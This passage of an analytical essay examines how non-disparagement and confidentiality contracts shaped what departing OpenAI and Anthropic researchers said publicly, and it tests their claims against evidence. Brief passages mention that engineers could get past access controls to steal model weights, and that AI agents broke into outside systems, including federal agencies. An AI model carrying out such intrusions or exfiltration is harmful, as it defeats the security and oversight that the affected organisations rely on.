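Piper replied in the comments that she was confident the release was broad. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the release later told her they had received it, and they had nothing obvious in common that would explain why OpenAI had picked them. Except for people with mutual agreements, everyone she knew of who had signed since 2019 had received the email. OpenAI had been less reliable about contacting people who signed before 2019, but it released those who asked. Piper's evidence is informal, but it is better than a count of public announcements, since most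 people don't want to advertise an old contract with a former employer.

A mutual agreement stops the company and the former employee from criticising each other. Piper said that Sutskever had one, and that the OpenAI staff who left to found Anthropic probably did too. Hilton guessed that the exception covered only the Anthropic founders and a handful of other senior people. The release therefore probably left out very few people, but they included some of those who knew most about OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever's public silence after May 2024 doesn't show that he was free to criticise OpenAI and chose not to.

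OpenAI never fully dealt with share sales. It told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that it did not expect this to change. Mowshowitz pointed out that this statement did not cover what they had signed or said. The five senators, led by Brian Schatz, asked whether OpenAI would give up its power to exclude critics from tender offers. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, which did not answer their question.

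### The complaint to the SEC and the senators' questions

On 1 July 2024, lawyers for "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They complained to the SEC, which polices financial markets, because its rules bar companies from using non-disclosure agreements to discourage people from reporting concerns to regulators. Senator Chuck Grassley's office released the letter, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

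Senator Warren's office (2024) later listed the four violations the lawyers alleged. The lawyers said the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, and that staff needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They said staff also had to keep agreements confidential when the agreements themselves broke securities law, and had to give up the payments Congress had created to reward whistleblowers.

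Only one of the four allegations is mainly about non-disparagement, so the May release could not have resolved the whole complaint even if it had reached everyone. The allegation about consent is arguably more serious for safety. A researcher whom OpenAI had released could have publicly called Altman reckless but, if the lawyers were right, would still have needed the company's permission to show a regulator the document that supported that opinion. OpenAI denied that its rules required such permission. It said that its whistleblower policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency, and that the company had updated its documents.

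The lawyers asked the SEC to make OpenAI hand over every contract that contained a non-disclosure agreement, including its agreements with investors, according to The Star's *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024). They argued that the SEC should penalise OpenAI even if the company was already reforming its contracts, so that other AI companies would not copy the old ones.

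Grassley (2024) followed with a letter to Altman on 1 August, asking whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms and requesting copies of the new agreements. He also asked how many times since 2023 employees had sought permission to disclose information to federal authorities, whether OpenAI had allowed it each time, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced. The question about permission was well chosen because even one refusal would have shown that OpenAI was enforcing the consent rule, though an absence of requests could have meant that employees had nothing to report or were afraid to ask.

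Grassley's staff had asked OpenAI for records twice in July. The company had not provided them when his letter became public, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). It instead repeated publicly that it had voided the non-disparagement terms in May. Grassley gave it until 15 August to reply.

OpenAI had told the five senators that its employee handbook now allowed reports to any government agency and banned retaliation, and that staff had been able to use an anonymous "Integrity Line" since March. A week after Grassley wrote, Warren's office asked which document would take precedence if the handbook conflicted with a severance or non-disclosure agreement. This mattered because an employer can usually rewrite a handbook at will, but a signed contract stays in force until someone releases the employee from it. The office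 also requested copies of the May and July messages to staff, which would have shown what OpenAI had released people from.

The clearest public result came from Senator Grassley. In 2025 he was promoting a bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cited his letter to OpenAI as part of the background. The SEC's response is harder to judge from outside. The agency normally investigates in private, so a lack of public action against OpenAI would not show that it had ignored the complaint.

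### Anthropic and the other labs

When the OpenAI story broke, Piper wrote that the other leading AI labs did not have similar policies. TikTok was the only other major company she had found doing something comparable. She was referring to the use of vested equity to obtain silence, so her remark does not show that other labs had no non-disparagement clauses. The contract drafter who spoke to Mowshowitz said they would be surprised if Anthropic did not use such clauses.

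At the end of June 2024, Habryka wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied within days that the company had never tied such terms to vested equity. He said it had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the US, but had started removing them in June. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns.

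Anthropic put less pressure on departing employees than OpenAI did. Someone who refused Anthropic's severance agreement would give up extra money, whereas people leaving OpenAI stood to lose pay they had already earned. But Anthropic had also obtained promises of silence that outsiders could not see, and it changed course only after the OpenAI scandal. Its promise not to enforce the terms covered only safety concerns, so a former employee who wanted to complain about, say, the company's treatment of its staff could not be sure of protection.

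In October 2024 Anthropic added two promises to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its policy for managing the risks of its models. It would not use non-disparagement terms in a way that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly, and it would let anyone who signed such a clause reveal that it existed. If Anthropic kept these promises, a non-disparagement clause cannot explain why Sharma's letter of February 2026 was so vague about the company, but a confidentiality agreement or Sharma's own preferences still could.

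The LessWrong discussion contains little about Google DeepMind. One commenter, evidently Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, said he had never been under any non-disparagement agreement. He did have a time-limited non-solicitation clause with Alphabet, Google's parent company, which he called "way more normal". His experience is weak evidence of what DeepMind asks of people who leave with a severance payment or after a dispute. A person who had visited DeepMind's London office for lunch in about 2017 recalled that every guest had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering research secrets.

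Meta has enforced a non-disparagement clause from a 2017 severance agreement. In March 2025 it persuaded an arbitrator to order Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, to stop promoting her critical memoir. Wynn-Williams was not an AI researcher, but the case shows that such a clause can have consequences many years after someone leaves. Piper said the other labs had no similar policies but did not list which labs she meant, so her remark is weak evidence about xAI, Musk's AI company, which was then barely a year old.

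### What a release leaves in place

A release leaves confidentiality agreements in force. According to Mowshowitz, even Kokotajlo, who refused to sign the exit papers, remained under one. The table shows how both kinds of contract, with typical wording, would apply to three things a former researcher might want to say in public about an imaginary company. The exact scope depends on the contract.

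| Statement | Non-disparagement clause | Confidentiality agreement | After a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The chief executive is reckless" | Bars it | Allows it if it reveals nothing internal | The researcher can say it |
| "The company launched Model K without the required safety review" | Bars it | Bars it unless the facts are already public | The confidentiality agreement still bars it |
| "Model K has the following architecture", meaning the unpublished design of the system | Allows it, since it isn't criticism | Bars it | The confidentiality agreement still bars it |

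The researcher gains the most freedom to give an opinion of the chief executive, but may not be as free to explain it. If a journalist asks for the reasons, an honest answer will probably involve a meeting, message or decision that the company has never made public. The researcher can then repeat the opinion, point to public facts or take a legal risk by answering fully.

Before a release, both contracts bar the statement about the skipped review, so lifting only one doesn't permit it unless the facts become public some other way. This happened with GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. In July the *Washington Post* reported that the company had squeezed the model's safety testing into a single week. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A former employee with a release could then criticise the one-week schedule by citing the newspaper.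 Adding that a particular test had not been finished on a particular day would have disclosed something new, which a confidentiality agreement could have covered. OpenAI told senators that its handbook would let a current employee take the same facts to a government agency, and some laws override contracts for such reports.

The release does not affect the statement about the architecture, and few people who objected to OpenAI's exit papers thought it should. Mowshowitz passed on an argument by Rob Bensinger, another critic of the agreements, that a company building very powerful AI should guard its technical secrets tightly. Bensinger objected that OpenAI let former staff praise it but not criticise it, which gave the public a falsely flattering picture. A confidentiality agreement can also distort the picture, though less directly, because the company can publish the internal facts that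 make it look good and keep the rest secret.

Barnes considered confidentiality agreements a bigger obstacle to criticism of the labs than non-disparagement clauses. Confidentiality agreements already barred criticism based on anything a person had seen inside, so she thought a non-disparagement clause mattered only for criticism based on public information. She added that even after releasing someone, a lab could become less willing to collaborate with the critic's new employer, apply its confidentiality rules more strictly, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still worked there.

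## What later interviews, open letters and essays added

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers when he resigned in April 2024, and Leopold Aschenbrenner refused when the company fired him the same month, so neither was bound by the non-disparagement clauses that OpenAI lifted in May. Both spoke publicly at length on 4 June, Kokotajlo in the *New York Times* and Aschenbrenner on a podcast. Miles Brundage and Steven Adler left OpenAI later that year and gave more specific accounts in 2025. All four chose when to speak and what to leave out, and nobody questioned them under oath.

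| Who | First statement | Later statement | Gap | Main checkable detail added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | One line on the forum LessWrong, spring 2024 | Newspaper interview and statement on X, 4 June 2024 | Under two months | A 2023 conversation with Altman, the record of a safety board, the value of his equity |
| Kokotajlo | The same line | Magazine interview, 26 August 2024 | About four months | The number of AGI safety staff who had left |
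| Aschenbrenner | None when OpenAI fired him in April 2024 | Podcast, 4 June 2024 | About two months after the dismissal | A memo to the board, a formal warning, the document he allegedly leaked |
| Brundage | Essay, 23 October 2024 | Posts on X, March 2025 | Over four months | How OpenAI released an earlier model |
| Adler | Post on X, January 2025 | Newspaper essay, October 2025 | Nine months | A safety problem that his team handled in 2021 |

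### Kokotajlo in 2024

Kokotajlo first explained his resignation publicly in a line on his LessWrong page, which Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo* quoted. He said he had quit OpenAI after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI", a reason nobody could check.

One forum user, simeon_c, suggested that funders might reimburse Kokotajlo for refusing to sign, and another asked how much he had given up. Kokotajlo answered that the equity was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement from when he joined, but had taken on no new obligations when he left. He wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI in future, and added, "I'm not sure what I'd want to say yet though".

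Kokotajlo also said he was a bit scared of media attention. People rarely explain at the time why they are saying so little, and his explanation had nothing to do with a non-disparagement clause. He had paid to stay free of one and did not yet know how he wanted to use that freedom. Confidentiality may have kept him from giving examples, but he could still have written a long critical essay and had not done so.

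In the June *New York Times* interview, which the NZ Herald also published, Kokotajlo put the equity at roughly $1.7 million. If that was 85% of what his family had, losing it would have left them with about $300,000. OpenAI gave the equity back after the Vox story, but he couldn't have known that would happen when he refused. His refusal is strong evidence that he meant what he said about OpenAI, though it doesn't show that he was right.

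The interview included part of the email he had sent his team in April. "The world isn't ready, and we aren't ready," he wrote, and he accused the company of "rationalising our actions". So he had been harsher in private than on his public page, though the lines the newspaper quoted did not mention a specific incident either.

Two of Kokotajlo's new claims concerned events inside the company. He said that in 2023 he told Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety", spending more time and resources on guarding against risks and less on racing to improve its models. He said Altman claimed to agree, but little changed afterward. His account of the conversation gives a person, a year and a subject, but unless someone else was in the room or took notes, only he and Altman can confirm it. The claim that little changed would be easier to test using OpenAI's budgets.

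He also said that the company's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down, including the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft staff that was meant to review powerful models before release. His main example was a Microsoft test in India that he had only been told about, and Microsoft said the test had not used OpenAI's models. Comparing a list of the board's reviews with the launch dates would show whether he was right.

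On the same day, Kokotajlo posted a statement on X, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in full in *OpenAI #8*. In it, Kokotajlo described the exit papers, warned that researchers still understand little about how these AI systems work, and complained that almost nobody oversees the companies building them. He also wrote that he had joined OpenAI hoping it would invest much more in safety research as its systems became more capable, and that people started resigning when they realised it wouldn't. He acknowledged that OpenAI accepted his decision when he said he couldn't sign.

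The estimate Kokotajlo gave Goldman in late August implied about fourteen departures from AGI safety work. Her article named ten people who had left: Leike, Sutskever, John Schulman, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov. Kokotajlo himself, Saunders, Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, whom OpenAI fired along with Aschenbrenner, bring the total to fourteen. Kokotajlo didn't say whom he was counting, so the match may be luck, but it does make the estimate look plausible.

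He was more speculative about why they left. He described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was published, but he named no paper that had been blocked. He also thought that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had been "consolidating power" since November 2023, when the board fired Altman and he returned within days. But he admitted that he'd had no access to what went on behind the scenes, so this was an inference, though he was better placed than most to make it. He also volunteered, against his own case, that some former members of Superalignment had moved to other teams where they could do similar work.

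OpenAI told the *Times* in June that it took pride in its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". It sent Goldman the same sentence in August. That sentence didn't answer the June claims, which were about a conversation with the chief executive and a safety board, or the August claims, which were about staff numbers and publishing.

### "A Right to Warn"

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter by Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), appeared on the day of Kokotajlo's *Times* interview. Kokotajlo helped organise the letter, which thirteen people signed, seven of them by name. Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI. Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who had previously worked at Anthropic, was still there. The six anonymous signatories were four current and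 two former OpenAI employees. No current OpenAI employee signed by name, which Kokotajlo attributed to fear of retaliation.

The open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked AI companies to stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risks, to let staff discuss risks openly as long as trade secrets stayed protected, and to set up an anonymous way for staff to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Its last request, the contentious one, was that companies not retaliate against someone who made confidential information about risks public after those other routes had failed. The letter added that staff should stay free to go straight to the public until an adequate anonymous channel existed.

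The letter's signatories described no incident at any company, so Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) was right to warn that anyone hoping for dramatic allegations would probably be disappointed. It counted only one specific complaint in Kokotajlo's interview, the one about Microsoft, which is a little harsh because the conversation with Altman was specific too.

The signatories' explanation was that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", except to the companies themselves. This makes some sense, because people asking for permission to disclose confidential facts can hardly disclose them in the request. But the explanation doesn't fit everyone who signed. Nanda wrote that he had nothing he wanted to warn about at his current or former employers, and that he signed partly to make clear that OpenAI was not the only target.

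Hilton's reasons, which Zvi Mowshowitz also reproduced, were about incentives. He said AI companies mostly reassure the public with voluntary commitments, and outsiders can't tell whether a company is keeping them. He called OpenAI's Preparedness Framework well drafted, but said the teams applying it might be given too little time to do the work properly and have nobody outside the company to tell. He did not say that this had happened.

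Platformer made a better criticism, that the people who sign such letters don't connect their general worries to particular products and decisions. A confidentiality agreement doesn't excuse this when the products and decisions are public, as they were in Hitzig's later essay on advertising. "A Right to Warn" could have named a launch and asked what testing had preceded it. It probably didn't because thirteen people from different companies would have had to agree on the example.

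Joshua Achiam, who then worked at OpenAI, objected to the last request. He thought it would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose secrets on their own judgment, and that it would have been enough to ask for the right to discuss risks without revealing confidential material. He said the labs had long let employees voice fears of catastrophe in public as long as they kept confidential information secret. He predicted that if safety researchers now reserved the right to disclose it, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings.

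Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed, citing her own experience. Colleagues had included her in launch discussions knowing that she might delay the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience shows that the outcome Achiam predicted isn't inevitable, but it involved trust in one person at another company, and she had not threatened to publish anything. If Achiam was right, safety staff who won the right to disclose information might end up with less of it to share.

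OpenAI answered that employees already had ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. Google declined to comment.

### Aschenbrenner's dismissal

The Information first reported that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and Izmailov for alleged leaks, but it wasn't clear what either man was supposed to have leaked. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on Superalignment, gave his version in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. It was much more detailed than anything Kokotajlo had said because Aschenbrenner was answering an accusation. The three researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026 gave detailed accounts for the same reason.

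He said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. He had written it in 2023 and sent it to three outside researchers for feedback, which he called normal practice at the time. Before sending it, he removed a reference to a future computing cluster. The document still linked to internal slides, but outsiders couldn't open them. When he pressed OpenAI to identify the confidential part, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

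Aschenbrenner thought this absurd, because OpenAI had publicly given Superalignment a four-year horizon when it announced the team in July 2023. But the public promise was to solve a research problem within four years, which is close to an internal assumption about when AGI will arrive but arguably reveals less. A reader with the document could quickly tell whether the line disclosed anything new.

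He also said that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's protections against foreign spies were "egregiously insufficient". He showed it to some colleagues and a couple of leaders, who mostly called it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. By his account, this angered the company's leaders, and human resources gave him a formal warning. Someone there told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage.

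Months later, before OpenAI dismissed him, a lawyer questioned him about his views on AGI, his loyalty to the company and what he had done during the board crisis. He was one of the few employees who had not signed the staff letter supporting Altman. By his account, the company told him that he would have received only a warning if not for the security memo.

There should be a lot of evidence for or against Aschenbrenner's account. If the memo, the written warning and the emails to the board exist, they could be produced, and board members could confirm that they received the memo. His claims about the remark on racism and the explanation given at his dismissal are weaker, because they depend on what somebody said in a meeting. Aschenbrenner also conceded that he could have been more diplomatic, and that it would have been reasonable for OpenAI to part with him over their disagreements. He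 turned down equity worth close to a million dollars so that he could speak freely. The equity had not quite vested, so OpenAI was offering him something extra for his signature, whereas it had threatened to take away what Kokotajlo had already earned.

OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment for *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. It answered a month later, after the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had broken into its internal messaging system in early 2023. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) repeated the main findings, that the hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from employees' discussions but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI told its staff about the breach in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI,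 according to Fortune (2024).

An OpenAI spokeswoman said Aschenbrenner's concerns "did not lead to his separation", according to Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents*. She also disputed his description of the company's security, "notably this incident", which she said OpenAI had dealt with and reported to its board before he joined.

OpenAI's reply probably did not rebut Aschenbrenner's account, because he had described an incident that happened while he was an employee, a few weeks after he wrote his memo. If the board heard about the messaging breach before he arrived, that breach cannot be the incident he meant. Fortune merged the two incidents by writing that the breach had led him to send the memo. According to a footnote in the podcast transcript, a link once attached to his remark had pointed to the wrong incident, but the footnote does not identify the right one.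 The *Times* therefore confirmed that OpenAI had kept a serious breach from the public, but probably not the breach Aschenbrenner described.

Aschenbrenner and OpenAI may disagree less about the dismissal than it seems. Aschenbrenner said that the warning he had received for sending the memo to the board counted against him. OpenAI could believe that his concerns were welcome, that taking them to the board was misconduct, and that this earlier misconduct justified dismissing him instead of giving him a second warning. Whether a company should discipline someone for telling its own board about weak security is a separate question, and Aschenbrenner seems to have the stronger case on it.

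Some people overstated Aschenbrenner's account when they repeated it. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that several dozen former colleagues had confirmed that such outside discussions were normal at OpenAI. Aschenbrenner had said that he'd talked to a few dozen former colleagues about his dismissal and that they all thought it was insane. They were reacting to his story, and he didn't claim they had confirmed any of it.

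### Brundage and Adler

Brundage's farewell essay was friendly enough that Altman was among the people who commented on drafts of it. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported Brundage's complaint that OpenAI had increasingly limited what he could say in published research. Brundage knew this firsthand, but he didn't name a paper or describe what the company had cut. He also complained of corner-cutting across the industry, but he based that on the companies' incentives, an argument that didn't require inside knowledge.

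Brundage's most quoted claim was that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI. He added that OpenAI's leaders would mostly agree. Altman had a chance to object to that before publication, which makes it slightly more credible than a typical claim about what one's bosses think. The claim about readiness was also milder than the headlines suggested, because Brundage went on to distinguish being ready now from being on track to be ready in time. Obsolete's *End of an Era* quoted that distinction.

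OpenAI replied that it was excited to learn from Brundage's work, and it had offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models. He had not decided whether to accept, because doing so might compromise his independence or appear to. Meyer suggested that Brundage also left because OpenAI had gradually handed parts of his job to newly hired policy executives. Brundage did not respond to the request for comment, so this motive is unconfirmed.

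Brundage criticised OpenAI more directly in March 2025, after it published a document on its approach to safety. In it, OpenAI treated its caution over GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as part of an older way of thinking. Brundage replied on X that OpenAI was rewriting history. He said it had released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each one, which was the same gradual approach it now recommended. Having worked on that release helped him notice the problem, but readers can check his account of the stages because OpenAI announced them publicly in 2019.

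Adler, who had led safety work for product launches at OpenAI, announced his departure in January 2025. Nolan reported that he called his time there "a wild ride with lots of chapters" and said he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development". He wondered whether humanity would survive long enough for him to raise a family. He criticized the whole industry and described no event at OpenAI. Even a lab that wants to be careful, he argued, faces rivals who can cut corners to catch up, which pushes everyone to speed up.

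Nine months later he did, in a *New York Times* essay responding to Altman's announcement that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. Altman had said that the company had reduced the serious mental health risks to users. Adler described an episode from 2021, when his product safety team found that people were using a role-playing game built on OpenAI's technology to produce sexual stories, some involving children. Journalists had covered the game's problems at the time, but Adler could describe how they looked to the team that had to deal with them. The rest of his argument needed no inside knowledge. He asked OpenAI to publish figures showing that the mental health risks had fallen, and he did not claim to know what the figures were.

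Brundage and Adler both said more in 2025 than when they left OpenAI. In each case, OpenAI had just published something related to the person's work there, which gave them something specific to disagree with. The lifting of the non-disparagement clause can't explain the change, because both left after OpenAI had promised to remove it from its standard exit papers.

Suchir Balaji spoke out without such a prompt. He left OpenAI in August 2024 after nearly four years as a researcher, and in October he told the *New York Times* that the company had broken copyright law in training its models. On the same day he published an essay that worked through the legal tests for fair use and made a mathematical argument about how to link a model's output to its training data. He claimed that ChatGPT had reduced traffic to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Anyone with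 the traffic figures can check this claim, and lawyers can dispute his reading of the law. OpenAI replied that it trained on publicly available data and that fair use protected the practice. The two sides disagreed mainly about the law, so Balaji's credibility as a witness mattered much less than Aschenbrenner's.

### Claims with a second source

Leike had complained in May 2024 that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Three weeks later, Aschenbrenner went further, saying that OpenAI had decided not to keep its promise to give the team 20% of its computing power, a promise it had used to recruit people. He was alleging a broken commitment, which is more specific than a complaint about shortage. But the two men worked on the same team, Aschenbrenner was partly citing press reports, and neither said what share the team received.

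Kokotajlo and Brundage, who held different jobs at OpenAI, both complained about publishing. In August 2024, Kokotajlo described pressure on research into the risks of AGI, and in October, Brundage described limits on his own papers. Brundage was on good terms with the company and had little reason to invent a grievance. Together, their accounts make it likely that OpenAI had tightened its control over what researchers could publish. They don't show whether it was suppressing bad news or, as many companies would, protecting its secrets and image.

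Much of the most checkable detail from 2024 came from anonymous sources. Two people told the *Times* about the hacked messaging system. Unnamed sources told *Fortune* that staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch, while the *Washington Post* had reported a single week. Some of these sources may also have published cautious farewells or signed "A Right to Warn", but outsiders cannot match them to their public statements. They could anonymously give reporters facts that a confidentiality agreement would have made risky to disclose under their own names.

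## What testimony to legislators added

When someone asked William Saunders in 2024 why he had quit OpenAI, he answered "no comment". That September, he told a Senate subcommittee under oath that he and hundreds of colleagues could have stolen the company's best AI models. Two years later, three more former researchers, Jacob Coxon, Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, testified to the New York City Council. Their warnings were more alarming than Saunders's, but they gave the council less new information about the companies they had left.

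### Saunders in the Senate, September 2024

Saunders left OpenAI in February 2024 after three years there. In June he signed "A Right to Warn", which described no incident at any company. In his written testimony for the hearing on 17 September, he said he had resigned because he lost faith that OpenAI would "make responsible decisions about AGI" by itself. Kokotajlo had given almost the same reason on his web page that spring, and nobody can check whether it was why either man resigned.

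Saunders was much more specific in one sentence of his testimony, where he said that during his time at OpenAI there were "long periods of time" when security weaknesses would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" get past the company's access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Access controls determine which employees can open which files. Stealing a model means copying the large file of numbers that makes it work, and once a copy leaves the company, nobody can reliably get it back.

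Saunders's testimony is strong on checkable detail. He named a model, gave a rough number of people, described the type of failure and limited his claim to the three years he worked at OpenAI. The company's security staff should have records of when they found each weakness, when they fixed it and who could have used it. But he didn't give dates or explain how anyone could have got around the controls, and "hundreds of other engineers" may mean most of the technical staff. He also did not allege that anyone had taken a model.

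He may have left out the method because publicly explaining how to get past the company's access controls could help a thief, particularly if the company had fixed only some of the weaknesses. Vagueness about security is therefore poor evidence that a former employee is afraid of the company's lawyers.

OpenAI's security was already a public issue, since Leopold Aschenbrenner had talked about his internal security memo in June. He and Saunders had both worked on the Superalignment team, so they may have known about the same problems or discussed them. Aschenbrenner was mainly worried about foreign governments, while Saunders's claim was about OpenAI's own staff. These worries overlap because a spy agency could gain access by recruiting or blackmailing an engineer. Saunders made the connection when he told the senators that AGI would be a target for theft by "foreign adversaries".

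In July, an OpenAI spokeswoman had disputed Aschenbrenner's description of the company's security. Neither a similar general defence nor the reply Saunders predicted, that OpenAI was improving, would rebut his testimony, because he described past weaknesses. OpenAI would need to show that the weaknesses had not existed, that they had lasted only briefly, or that far fewer people could have exploited them.

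The May 2024 release from non-disparagement terms explains at most part of why Saunders could say this. If he had signed the exit papers, the release freed him to tell the Senate that OpenAI's security "was not prioritized", but not to describe the weaknesses. "A Right to Warn" said in June that confidentiality agreements were blocking its signatories from speaking, yet three months later Saunders disclosed an internal security failure. He may have thought that such a general description was safe, or that OpenAI would look bad if it took action against a Senate witness.

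### The rest of Saunders's testimony

Saunders spent most of his testimony on forecasts and proposals. He thought it plausible that a company could build AGI "in as little as three years", or by September 2027. He warned that such systems could carry out cyberattacks on their own or help people create new biological weapons. He understood the technology and his predictions were serious, but no OpenAI document could have confirmed them in 2024.

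Saunders supported his claims by citing o1, a model that OpenAI had announced a few days before the hearing. As a teenager he had trained for years for an international computer science competition, and he said that OpenAI's systems had gone from failing to qualify for it to winning a gold medal. He also said that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Both claims can be checked, but Saunders had left OpenAI seven months before the announcement, so he was presumably relying on what the company had published rather than on inside information.

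He was vaguer about OpenAI's safety testing. He credited the company with pioneering some of the tests for dangerous abilities, then said it had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor", without naming a model or a test. He could have cited the newspaper reports about GPT-4o's hurried safety testing, so a confidentiality agreement doesn't really excuse the lack of examples.

Saunders also told the senators that the leaders of Superalignment and many of its key researchers had resigned after "struggling to get the resources they needed". That made him the third member of the team to complain publicly about resources, after Jan Leike and Aschenbrenner. Their agreement is decent evidence of a shortage, but none of the three said how much computing power the team received, which would have been far more useful to the committee.

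Saunders asked for a clear point of contact in government for people inside AI companies, and legal protection for employees who used it. He wanted outside experts to test models before and after release, with the companies obliged to share the results. He also supported an independent oversight body and mandatory transparency, and praised the framework already proposed by Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who were leading the hearing. Committees tend to invite witnesses whose experience supports what the committee already wants to do, and witnesses who want a law have good reason to back one that has already been proposed. This casts little doubt on Saunders's security claim, because his case for the framework would have been just as strong without it.

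### Coxon's thread

The New York hearing took place on 5 October 2026, after a string of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, including those of several federal agencies, according to Chen. The council was considering ten bills on AI. All 51 members were invited to take part, a format the council had not used since 2022. Stan reported that Coxon testified in person and Kokotajlo and Turner remotely.

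Coxon's account is unusually easy to follow because he gave all of it in four weeks. He posted his resignation thread on X on Tuesday 8 September, according to Huamani's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), and most of the coverage followed the next day. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Singularity Paradox* noted that it was his first tweet and that he had not spoken publicly about his fears of AI before.

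Coxon, who had spent three years in total at OpenAI and Anthropic working on how to train AI models, wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he thought OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would be as responsible. He did not describe any meeting, launch or skipped test at either company.

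Coxon's most quoted claim was that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Because the claim is about what a group of people believe, members of that group can say whether it is right, and two did so almost immediately. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

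Hubinger and Marks still worked at Anthropic and had more to lose than Coxon, which makes their support valuable. But it was narrower than it looked, because Hubinger was talking about the next ten years, while Coxon's deadline was the end of the decade, less than half as far away. Two researchers who work on safety may also be more worried than their colleagues in sales or engineering, so an anonymous staff survey would be a better test of opinion at the company.

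Hubinger's reply also suggests that Anthropic's contracts had not kept Coxon's main point hidden. Hubinger, a current team leader, said in public that the company's technology might kill everyone and that the company had no plan to prevent this, so Coxon could probably have said the same without resigning. The belief was also fairly well known. Nolan pointed to a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The thread attracted attention because Coxon had quit over that belief.

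Forlini (2026) complained two days later that Coxon had not answered the most essential question, what people were supposed to do about it. Coxon gave general readers a warning but no way to act on it. He did urge his fellow researchers to think about what the next few years would feel like, and asked whether they should keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions".

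### Coxon's interviews

Coxon did not respond to the Associated Press, but he talked to the *Wall Street Journal*, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, and to *WIRED*, according to Gonzales (2026) in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. His 9 September interview with Axios was the most useful for judging the thread.

In Axios' *Scoop*, Coxon said he had left Anthropic after four months, two months short of the six that employees had to stay before any of their equity vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Anthropic's personnel records could confirm the dates and the vesting rule, but these details concern Coxon's motives and not the company's conduct.

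Kokotajlo's sacrifice was different, because he made it to stay free to criticise OpenAI. Coxon lost his equity by leaving early, and would have lost it even if he had posted nothing. Losing it makes his alarm look sincere, but it doesn't suggest that Anthropic was paying for silence. He also still held equity in OpenAI, but this financial interest doesn't seem to have softened his criticism, which was at least as hard on OpenAI as on Anthropic.

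Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would in future have to "cut corners" or "skip steps in the oversight process". Someone who had read only the thread, which said that neither company was acting responsibly, could easily have assumed that he had witnessed such compromises. The two statements can both be true if he meant that taking part in the race is itself irresponsible, however carefully a company behaves. But that is a much weaker charge than the one many readers probably took from the thread.

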